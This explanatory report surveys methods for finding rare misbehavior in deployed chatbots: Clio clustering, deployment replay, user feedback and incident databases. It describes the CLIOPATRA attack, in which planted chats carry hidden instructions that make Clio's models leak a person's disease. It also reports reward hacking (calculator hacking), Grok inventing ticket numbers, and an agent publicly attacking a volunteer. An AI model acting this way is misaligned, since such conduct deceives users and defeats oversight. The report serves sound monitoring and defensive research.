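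Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined sycophancy. From a million conversations held in March and April, the company kept 639,000 from separate users and found about 38,000 in which people asked for personal advice. An automatic grader judged Claude's replies sycophantic in 9 percent of these. The rate was 25 percent for advice on relationships and 38 percent for spirituality. When users pushed back against Claude's view, it was 18 percent, twice the rate in other conversations. Sycophantic advice appeared in about 1 in 190 of all 639,000 conversations, so a single average would have made the fault look minor.

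### Why rare problems drop out

When Anthropic introduced Clio, it explained that the tool has a minimum group size because rare topics might be specific to individuals. The minimum also hides rare problems. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and the sample is a million. To meet the minimum, a behavior must occur in at least 1 in 20,000 of the sampled conversations, and k-means must put all of those conversations in the same group. For a behavior that occurs once in 10 million conversations, an analyst would need about 500 million conversations to expect 50 cases, which would cost about $244,000 at the 2024 price. Groups below the minimum can also be merged with others under a broader title, which can make a rare problem unrecognizable even when its conversations are kept.

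Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is not useful for finding rare patterns. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore runs it without the minimum size and without the final privacy check. Staff can trace those results to individual accounts, so Anthropic lets only a few people see them.

### Getting private information out of the summaries

Even the protected version can leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio to learn which disease a particular person had discussed with a chatbot. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. The experiment mixed 100 invented medical chats, tested one at a time, with 1,000 real chats from WildChat.

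The attack exploited Clio's minimum group size. With a minimum of 50, the attacker planted 49 chats that closely resembled what the target would have written. If Clio put the target's chat in the same group, the group reached 50 and Clio published a summary of it. Otherwise Clio discarded the group. Each planted chat also contained hidden instructions. Some told Clio's first model to copy the text without rewording it, and others told the summarizing model to name the disease.

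An attacker who guessed from only the age, gender and symptom was right 22 percent of the time. The table gives Clio's results on different families of models.

| Models running Clio | Correct, searching summaries for disease names | Correct, with a language model reading the summaries | Attacker found a disease in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 34% | 39% | 17% |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 37% | 42% | 20% |
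| Gemma (Google) | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 71% | 81% | 65% |

The first two columns of results include lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever the summary didn't help. The last column is therefore the better measure of what Clio revealed. When the attacker found a disease in the summary, it was the right one every time for Claude, LLaMA and Gemma, and 98 percent of the time for Qwen.

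The attack weakens as Clio analyzes more chats, because Clio less often groups the planted chats with the target's. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack revealed the disease of 26 percent of targets when Clio analyzed 1,000 chats, 8 percent at 10,000 and 2 percent at 100,000.

Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's final privacy check 163 summaries from which they had extracted the disease, and it flagged none. More than half got the best possible privacy score, because each detail seemed generic on its own. A stronger model did no better as the checker.

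A defense called differential privacy worked better. It adds random noise so that including or removing any one conversation barely changes the published result. Annamalai and colleagues tested URANIA, a system that uses this defense, at two settings. At the stricter setting, the diseases the attacker extracted were correct only 15 to 51 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 58 to 100 percent at the looser one. Both settings are looser than those in normal use, yet even settings this loose make URANIA's summaries noticeably less useful. For example, the summaries cover fewer topics.

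In an appendix, Anthropic says that an attacker could plant conversations, but that the effort would far outweigh the reward. The company publishes a sample's dates only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act, and the planted conversations would still have to be selected in random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

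The sampling argument seems the stronger one for occasional studies. If a study samples 1 conversation in 1,000, the attacker needs to plant about 49,000 copies, and the target's own chat still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, no matter how many copies are planted. But a thorough search for rare problems would examine all traffic, and so would lose this protection.

Stronger privacy protections also make the search less sensitive. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, after a team from Imperial College London linked one group to a popular open-source project. The team could not identify any user in the two weeks it had. If the minimum rises tenfold, a problem must be ten times as common to appear in a sample of the same size. A CLIOPATRA attacker would also need to plant ten times as many chats, but automated accounts would make that easier.

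Anthropic also draws a new random sample for each study, which makes it harder to identify someone by combining results. But this prevents researchers from following the same person for months, and some problems take that long to appear.

According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use sorts chats under labels chosen in advance and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Fixed labels are less likely to expose private details, but they cannot reveal a kind of behavior that nobody has written a label for.

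### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Aggregate analysis can describe a model only after people have used it. Deployment replay, which OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation, moves part of the search to before the release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out the procedure:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep everything up to that message, and delete what followed.
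2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Grade every reply against the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the same graders and compare.

OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Eleven of the 20 entries on the list were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

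OpenAI ran the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, but publicly registered those for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the method and registered final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a behavior with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Replay predicted the direction of change more often than OpenAI's challenging prompts did, but the comparison covers only 13 cases, of which replay got 12 right (92 percent) and the prompts 7 (54 percent). When changes smaller than a factor of 1.5 are included, replay got 20 of 27 cases right and the prompts 16.

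For GPT-5.4, replay was a more accurate predictor than the previous model's rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rate stayed roughly the same. So replay is most useful when a new model behaves differently, though a team cannot know beforehand which behaviors will change.

To find the source of the errors, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates. The replayed rates often differed because the replay did not match the live product, for example in how the model's tools worked. Without those mismatches, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix the replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

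Replay also avoids the problem that models recognize conventional tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1 percent of replayed conversations and nearly all of the conventional tests.

### Calculator hacking

One new kind of misbehavior, calculator hacking, appeared in ChatGPT during these releases, beginning with GPT-5.1. The model did sums in the browser tool and presented them as a search. OpenAI regards this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores in training without doing what its developer wanted. Few users would have reported it, since they got an answer and had little reason to check how the model had used its tools.

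OpenAI later had GPT-5.1 answer conversations from the time of GPT-5, and the automatic search found calculator hacking in the replies. The search would have found the problem before release if OpenAI had run it then. The old conversations did not need to contain the behavior, because GPT-5.1 produced it in its new replies. But this was a single, fairly common problem, and OpenAI already knew about it when it ran the search. The paper calls this limited evidence.

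OpenAI's forecast of this same behavior's rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The previous model's rate, 11 per 100,000 replies, was much closer to the true rate of 35.2. A team can therefore find a new behavior through a replay and still badly misjudge how common it is, so it should treat its first estimate of the rate with suspicion.

OpenAI puts the method's limit at behaviors that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a product that handles 100 million messages a day, a behavior that rare would still occur about 500 times a day.

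The limit is higher still for unknown kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found nothing new, but it assumed that the search would detect a new behavior only if the sample contained at least ten examples. Allowing for chance and for as many as ten new kinds at once, the result rules out only new behaviors more common than about 1 in 35,000, a rate that would produce nearly 2,900 cases a day in the same product. The calculation also assumes that the search never misses a behavior with at least ten examples.

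### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' conversations, but anyone can download WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to people who agreed to have their conversations published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehavior. Because they worked at OpenAI, they were able to compare the results with the models' real rates of misbehavior.

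Estimates of how often behaviors occur in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on replays of WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. Comparing two models on WildChat replays correctly showed which behaved better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The WildChat replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate. With 100,000 conversations, a behavior must occur in about 1 in 33,000 replies to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once.

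The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior that Sheahan and Carroll linked most closely to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the others. This is not surprising, as two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3 percent were only a greeting. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on dishonesty and similar misbehavior only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

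Outsiders can use WildChat to compare models from different companies, which no developer can do with its own records. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were nearly identical. Petri uses invented scenarios with much higher stakes, so the agreement may mean that both methods mostly measure a model's general quality. The judge was also made by OpenAI, one of the companies being compared, and replacing it with an older OpenAI model did not remove that problem.

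### Choosing what to sample, what to grade and how often

A random sample shows how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use, but most of the graded replies are harmless. A team can instead focus on conversations where problems are likely. OpenAI's LASER method, for example, uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick the conversations most worth examining.

Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 conversation in a million, and a classifier can pick out 1 percent of traffic that contains 80 percent of the cases. The rate in that slice is 1 in 12,500, so grading 100,000 conversations from it should find about eight cases, while a random sample of the same size would probably find none. Multiplying the slice's rate by 1 percent gives most of the overall rate, and a smaller sample from the rest of the traffic can be used to check for cases the classifier missed. This works only for behaviors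 similar enough to known ones that a classifier can recognize the kinds of conversations where they occur.

In its guidance study, Anthropic used selected conversations differently. It took chats that users had sent as feedback, in which older models had been sycophantic, and had new models continue them as if the new models had written the earlier replies. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This test compares the two models fairly under pressure but, like OpenAI's challenging prompts, is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter the problem.

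When a behavior is rare, most of the replies a grader flags can be false alarms. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 shows a behavior, and the grader wrongly flags 1 good reply in 1,000. Among 100,000 replies, it will flag about 10 real cases and 100 false ones. Someone has to read the flagged conversations to tell them apart, and privacy rules restrict who can do so. In the guidance study, Anthropic checked its graders by hand only on a small set of conversations that users had agreed to share. It makes sense to use fixed categories with tested graders to measure rates, and open-ended grouping to find candidates for new categories. Two Clio runs on the same data produce different groups, so a change in a group's size from one week to the next may not reflect a real change in the conversations.

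A single comparison before and after a release can also mislead. OpenAI found that the rates of many behaviors varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, partly because it changed the product's instructions. This is a reason to measure continuously, and to measure again after changes to the harness as well as to the model. OpenAI scored its GPT-5.4 forecasts on conversations from the second and third weeks after release, which is adequate for judging forecasts but far too late for catching a fault like the flattery update. A team therefore also needs to grade a small sample every day, starting on the first day after release.

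Searching more often won't reveal problems that occur only in conversations the search leaves out. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT excluded business customers, programmers using the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed the use of their data. People may well choose temporary chats for their most sensitive conversations, in which case excluding them matters more than the number of such chats suggests. In a separate experiment, OpenAI replayed roughly 120,000 trajectories (full records of an agent's steps) from coding agents, but all of them came from its own employees.

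Old conversations also cannot include the things people will try only because a new model can do them. Replay regenerates a single reply, so it does not show how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but those experiments covered only behaviors that a grader can recognize in one reply.

OpenAI counts a reply as a fabricated fact only if the model's private reasoning indicates that it knew the statement was untrue. If a later model writes down less of its reasoning, the measured rate will fall even if the model deceives users just as often.

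## Collecting reports from ordinary users

A developer has records of what its model wrote, but they seldom show whether the user minded. Users express that mainly by pressing a thumbs button, writing a comment, contacting customer support or posting in public.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A thumbs rating records whether one person liked a reply, and the developer usually gets the conversation along with it. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 rated exchanges to trace changes in Claude's behavior over a year, because ordinary chats from that far back were no longer available.

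Few users press the feedback buttons that rate a model's replies. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google programmers who used the company's internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The programmers made about 36,000 requests and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6 percent.

Ratings also miss harm that the user has not recognized. Users rated risky Claude conversations highly, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. When they had acted on Claude's advice, and often said they regretted it, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Training a model on such ratings can make a problem worse, as OpenAI did with its flattery update of April 2025.

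A complaint's share of thumbs-down ratings can rise even when the behavior behind it hasn't changed. Suppose that of every 100 such ratings, 80 are for broken code and 20 for an irritating tone. If a new model halves the coding errors but keeps the same tone, complaints about tone rise from 20 to 33 percent of the total. Tracking complaints per million conversations is therefore safer than tracking each complaint's share.

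### Why people with serious problems pass over the buttons

In October 2026, Frik, Bernd and colleagues, working with the online marketplace eBay, published *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study of how companies collect feedback on AI features. They inspected 40 popular products and found that eight had no way to give feedback. They then built a prototype and tried it on 13 eBay users. Each user imagined running into a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate reply, and showed the researchers how they would report it to eBay.

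People who imagined a merely unhelpful reply went straight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some who imagined a more serious or technical problem skipped the buttons, especially if they assumed that these only counted votes, and searched the menus for a way to report the problem or reach customer support. Some expected, or at least wanted, to report it to the chatbot itself.

Reporting a problem to the chatbot itself can be worse than not reporting it, because a user who believes the company has the report has no reason to send another. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists a case from X in which Grok spent months inventing ticket numbers, review queues and 48-to-72-hour waits for edits that users had submitted to xAI's online encyclopedia, though it had no access to any ticket or review system.

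The feedback forms attached to the thumbs buttons have faults too. Their multiple-choice lists always covered the quality of the reply but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put harm under a separate "Report" option, in a place where users might never look. The wording was also a problem, since the eBay users took "unsafe" to mean mainly physical danger. Most of the products gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback.

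Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every kind of problem, with a visible label beside them, and adding a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu. They also suggest a link to customer support. A flag next to the thumbs did not work because some people couldn't tell how it differed from thumbs-down.

In the study, thirteen people aged 36 to 70 acted out imaginary problems in front of a researcher. This can show where a form confuses users, but not how many reports are lost as a result. Still, the study is good reason for a team to expect its thumbs data to underrepresent serious problems. The number of reports can also change suddenly, with no change in the model, if a company moves its reporting option or rewords the list, so the team should record the dates of these interface changes alongside the model's release dates.

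### Written comments and support messages

Unlike a thumbs-down, a written comment can explain what was wrong, but people rarely write one, and the comments they do write are often short. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which only about 4 percent contained any feedback in the user's own messages, much of it as vague as "wrong". They also interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and built a version of the chat interface with aids for giving feedback. In a trial, 20 people commented more often and more usefully with the aids than with ordinary ChatGPT.

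Developers can also collect feedback that users give unintentionally. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each programmer's next message, assuming that a frustrated message follows a bad reply. The model tended to mistake pasted error messages for anger, so they had it judge each message it had marked negative again, using only the text the programmer had written. The method found a positive or negative signal in about 8 percent of requests, more than 13 times as many as thumbs ratings did, and nearly all of it was negative. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 85 percent of the negative labels.

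They agreed with only 75 percent of the neutral labels, which covered about three quarters of all requests. If the sample was typical, the method missed a mood in roughly 19 percent of requests, more than twice as many as it caught. It also cannot assess the last reply in a conversation, because no message follows it, so it misses the reply that makes a user give up in disgust. Like the thumbs, the method records only what the user noticed.

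Praise from users is also unreliable. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), positive feedback was rare in two public collections of chats, while negative feedback was common in later messages. The requests that drew praise were also slightly more toxic than random requests. Some users were probably praising the model for giving them something offensive.

When a user reports a problem to customer support, staff can write back and ask which model the person was using, what they typed and whether it happened again. Support may also hear from people like those in Frik and colleagues' study who considered the thumbs buttons too trivial for their problem. But users often describe the conversation from memory instead of attaching it, and support desks mainly handle problems with payments and accounts. Unless staff have a category for the model's behavior, they may apologize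 and close the case without leaving a record that a team searching for such problems could find. The category is easy to add, and it is most useful if staff also ask for the date and a link to the chat.

### Posts in public

People also complain on Reddit, X and similar sites, where outsiders can read the complaints and other users can reply that they have seen the same thing. In August 2026, the journalist Graham Barlow described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* how the chatbot swore during a casual conversation about an anime series, before he had sworn himself. His colleagues had noticed the swearing too, and a quick search turned up two Reddit threads about it.

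Several independent reports within a few days are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show how often ChatGPT swears or whether it swears more than it did in July. Barlow found the threads because he was looking for them. Posts like these usually leave out the model version and the user's settings, and a screenshot may start halfway through the conversation, after the user has asked for rude replies.

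Users can produce better evidence with some help. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 people spent three weeks looking for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text. They used a tool that let them compare the results of different prompts side by side, see what others had found and fill in a structured report. Staff at AI companies who read the reports thought they could act on them. In an earlier trial, people found more to object to when they tested subjects from their own lives, such as places where they had lived, but most tested such subjects only when told to. A company could similarly ask anyone who files a complaint to change one detail of the prompt, try again and send both results.

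### Turning complaints into a finding

To turn a cluster of complaints into a finding, an analyst needs something to count. The analyst then compares its frequency before and after a release and checks whether it is concentrated in one part of the product. OpenAI took about four months to do all of this for an odd habit of its models.

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Because familiarity is hard to measure, the company checked for specific verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's replies asked colleagues to add those words to the check. The model was using the creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52 percent.

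Users did not have to mention goblins for this to work. Their complaints prompted the search, and one employee suggested the word on a hunch. But a verbal tic is only a proxy for the original complaint. Removing every goblin would not have made the model's tone any less familiar, so a team that fixes the feature it counted still has to check whether the complaints stop.

A 175 percent rise means that the word became 2.75 times as common, which could still be very rare. Suppose it had appeared in 1 reply in 100,000. An analyst would then expect about 10 cases in a million replies from before the release and about 27 in a million from after it. The gap of 17 is almost three times the typical chance variation of about 6, which would be convincing for a single word chosen in advance. But if the analyst had checked 500 words, about one of them would rise that much by luck, so the count is worth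 repeating on fresh replies. It should leave out replies in which the user mentioned the word first, because users talking about a new fantasy game could otherwise look like a change in the model.

OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming and seems not to have pursued the matter until GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, when both staff and users noticed far more mentions of creatures. This time, OpenAI split the count by product setting. "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered, accounted for 2.5 percent of replies but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy reply therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average reply under other settings.

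OpenAI argued that an ordinary internet fashion would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because people who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy. OpenAI found stronger evidence by using Codex to compare replies the model had written to the same tasks during training, with and without the creature words. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

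The remaining third of the mentions were in replies to people who had not chosen Nerdy. OpenAI found that as mentions of goblins became more common in training under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. It also described how the habit could reinforce itself, because using a model's own replies as examples for later training strengthens any tic in them. A search of the later training data also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

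In mid-March OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the score that favored goblins, and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them. If the habit began with GPT-5.1, it was discovered within a few weeks, although OpenAI says it may have started earlier. Finding the cause took much longer, which allowed the habit to carry over into GPT-5.5. If the pattern was already there in November, splitting that month's count by personality might have revealed the connection four months sooner, with little work.

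### When the behavior itself is public

Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were easy to find because Grok answers people in public threads on X, where anyone following a thread can see a bad reply, copy it and share it.

Only one person can report a reply in a private chat. If 1 reader in 10,000 would report a given reply, the chance of at least one report is 0.01 percent in a private chat and about 39 percent for a public reply with 5,000 readers. Journalists and campaign groups also read public posts. Reuters' *Antisemitic Posts on X by Grok Chatbot Raise Questions about Musk's xAI* (2025) reported that Grok's posts came down after complaints from X users and the Anti-Defamation League, a group that fights antisemitism.

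According to xAI's account, quoted by Engadget, the company updated the bot at 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, saw the bad replies the next morning and began investigating. It disabled the bot at about 3 PM on July 8, 16 hours after the update. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), published at 6:08 PM Pacific time that day, included xAI's statement that it was removing posts. If the update caused the replies, they were discovered within 13 hours.

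It is less clear who made the discovery. In the later account, xAI "observed undesired responses", which suggests that its staff noticed them. But the statement from the evening of July 8, reproduced by ABC News, refers to xAI "being made aware of the content" and thanks "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify problems quickly. Users probably noticed first, so an accurate list of problems would credit them with the discovery and treat xAI's morning observation as confirmation.

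xAI then found the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones matter. It identified three lines in Grok's instructions. Besides the line about not being afraid to offend, one told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, they made Grok repeat whatever hatred was already in a thread. This also complicates any estimate of how common the behavior was. Once the posts became news, people probably came to provoke more of them, so a count from the afternoon of July 8 would mix ordinary use with adversarial search.

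Problems can be found this quickly only when the model's output is public. Most conversations with language models are private and reach the public only if a user shares them. Because the posts were removed, later researchers had to rely on screenshots.

### Searching shared conversations

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research group, looked for scheming in conversations that users had shared on X. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The researchers also included related behavior, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

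The researchers' programs collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful posts, removed the clearly irrelevant ones and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored it from 0 to 9.

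A claim without evidence scored 2. A post scored 3 if it had some evidence but an ordinary mistake was at least as likely an explanation as scheming or a related behavior. To reach the cutoff of 5, a post needed a clear transcript or screenshot, and scheming or a related behavior had to be the more plausible explanation. The researchers instructed the model to choose the lower score when in doubt. Of the 183,420 posts, 895 reached the cutoff. After the researchers merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

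The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70 and Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. That is good for such a subjective judgment, but the number of incidents depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left 182. None scored 9 and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected it.

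Over the five months, incidents rose much faster than discussion:

| | First month | Last month | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Incidents scoring 5 or more | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

More talk about scheming is unlikely to explain the rise in incidents by itself, because incidents and discussion would then have risen at about the same rate. Instead, the share of screened posts that scored 5 or more tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The increase in incidents per day was also far too large to be due to chance.

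But the figures don't establish that models became more likely to scheme. After allowing for growth in discussion, about a threefold rise remains, and a threefold increase in agent use could account for all of it without any change in the models. Nobody outside the companies knows how many agent sessions took place, and several new agent products came out during those months, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run a person's email. People may also have become better at documenting what went wrong, which could raise the figures because a post with a full screenshot scores higher than one with a vague description. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities without choosing among them.

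Some of the incidents may not be scheming. An agent that deletes the wrong files may simply have misunderstood the request, and a few screenshots may be fake. Many other incidents are never posted on X, whose users include unusually many technology professionals. Programmers often cannot publish their employers' work, and less technical users may not realize that anything is wrong.

These posts are most useful to a search team as leads. A single credible transcript shows that a behavior can occur outside a laboratory, and a program can collect it within minutes after it is posted. Most of the 698 incidents were missing from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. A developer whose model appears in such a post can search its logs for similar trajectories and divide the number of cases by the number of sessions to see whether the behavior itself is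 becoming more common.

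## Correcting for what users do not report

Ratings, complaints and screenshots cover only the cases that somebody noticed and reported. Underreporting is the gap between the problems people encounter and those that get recorded. A team has to estimate that gap before it can say how common a problem is or how many problems it has missed.

### Where cases drop out

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public database of AI incidents as a funnel. A chatbot's misbehavior can drop out at any of five points before it reaches the database.

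Users can report a problem only if they notice it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 890 gave usable answers about whether they check what AI tells them. About 24 percent rarely or never did. Another 11 percent checked when an answer looked suspicious, which doesn't help with plausible errors. Some users also don't notice a problem because they believe the false things that harm them. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which Claude users came to believe conspiracy theories or other false stories and often acted on them. Most of these users still believed the stories.

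To report a problem, the user must then blame the AI for it. Someone who sends a message that a chatbot wrote and loses a friend over it may blame the friend instead.

Next, the user must tell somebody. Many people would be embarrassed to show anyone a conversation about their marriage, and those who do report a problem may not get help. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of AI companions said that when they reported harm, the platforms deflected, blamed them or never answered. One filed a formal disability-rights complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing for over a month.

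A database must then record the case. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, most of whom submit articles they happen to read, so a case that never made the news is unlikely to be included. By the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study, 123 named people had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions.

Finally, an editor must decide that the case is in scope. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. When harm builds up over months, there is no such event to submit.

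If 30 percent of the remaining cases pass each of the five stages, about 1 in 400 cases pass all five (0.3 to the fifth power). If 60 percent pass each stage, about 1 in 13 pass all five. So if two problems are equally common but one is twice as likely to pass each stage, that one will appear in the database 32 times as often.

### Which problems survive

The problems that get reported are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, with a victim who complains publicly in English. Grok's antisemitic posts met nearly all of these conditions. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that marks down residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

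Chatbot users also tend not to report problems that embarrass or please them. The accounts people do volunteer cannot show how common such problems are. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 volunteered accounts of mental harm because no surveillance data existed, and it does not estimate prevalence.

### What the incident databases contain

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) merged three public databases and, after removing duplicates, had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. About two thirds came from a monitor that gathers news reports automatically and is run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The databases' shares differ even more on narrower subjects. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came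 from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

The OECD monitor's larger number is partly an overcount, because the monitor processes news in four-day windows and can list a later article about the same event as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the subject, three individual cases remained.

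Companies add little to the record. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US financial regulator, and found only 33 of them in the companies' filings. The sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI. The records for 865 of the incidents did not include the date the harm began, so nobody could calculate their discovery latency.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active were current or former editors. Sampling bias affects the statistics so heavily that Richards and colleagues used the database mainly to study how companies and the public respond to failures. A search team can also use a database to learn that a kind of problem exists, but should not rank problems by their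 number of entries.

### Separating harm from use and reporting

The number of recorded cases equals the amount of use times the frequency of harm per use times the chance that a case is recorded. The number of useful reports in a latency estimate is a similar product.

If the number of reported cases triples, use may have tripled, the model may have become three times as harmful, or a famous lawsuit may have made journalists three times as likely to cover such cases. The number would also triple if use grew sixfold while harm per use halved, so it can rise even as a model improves.

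Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these causes. The analyst first specifies what kind of harmful event to count, among which subjects (people, conversations or systems), with what opportunity to come to harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, in each of two periods.

Evidence for estimates of harm and exposure falls into four tiers. The best is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. The second is a combination of partial sources, and the third is a range estimated by experts. In the fourth, that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree, and the analyst should decline to give a number. Confidence in the result should match confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

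The last step is to compare the two trends, which gives one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A comparison over time is safer than an absolute number because a constant bias cancels out. If a database captures 1 percent of cases in each of two years, the percentage change between them is still correct. If it captures 1 percent in the first year and 2 percent in the second, harm appears to double even if the actual amount stayed the same.

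### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on American users who talked to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 included the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

The AI Incident Database had two matching cases for 2024. For 2025 it had 12 entries, which the researchers' program estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Taken literally, that is at least a 5,000-fold rise, but almost all of it came from an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and an assessment of chatbot characters that promote harm.

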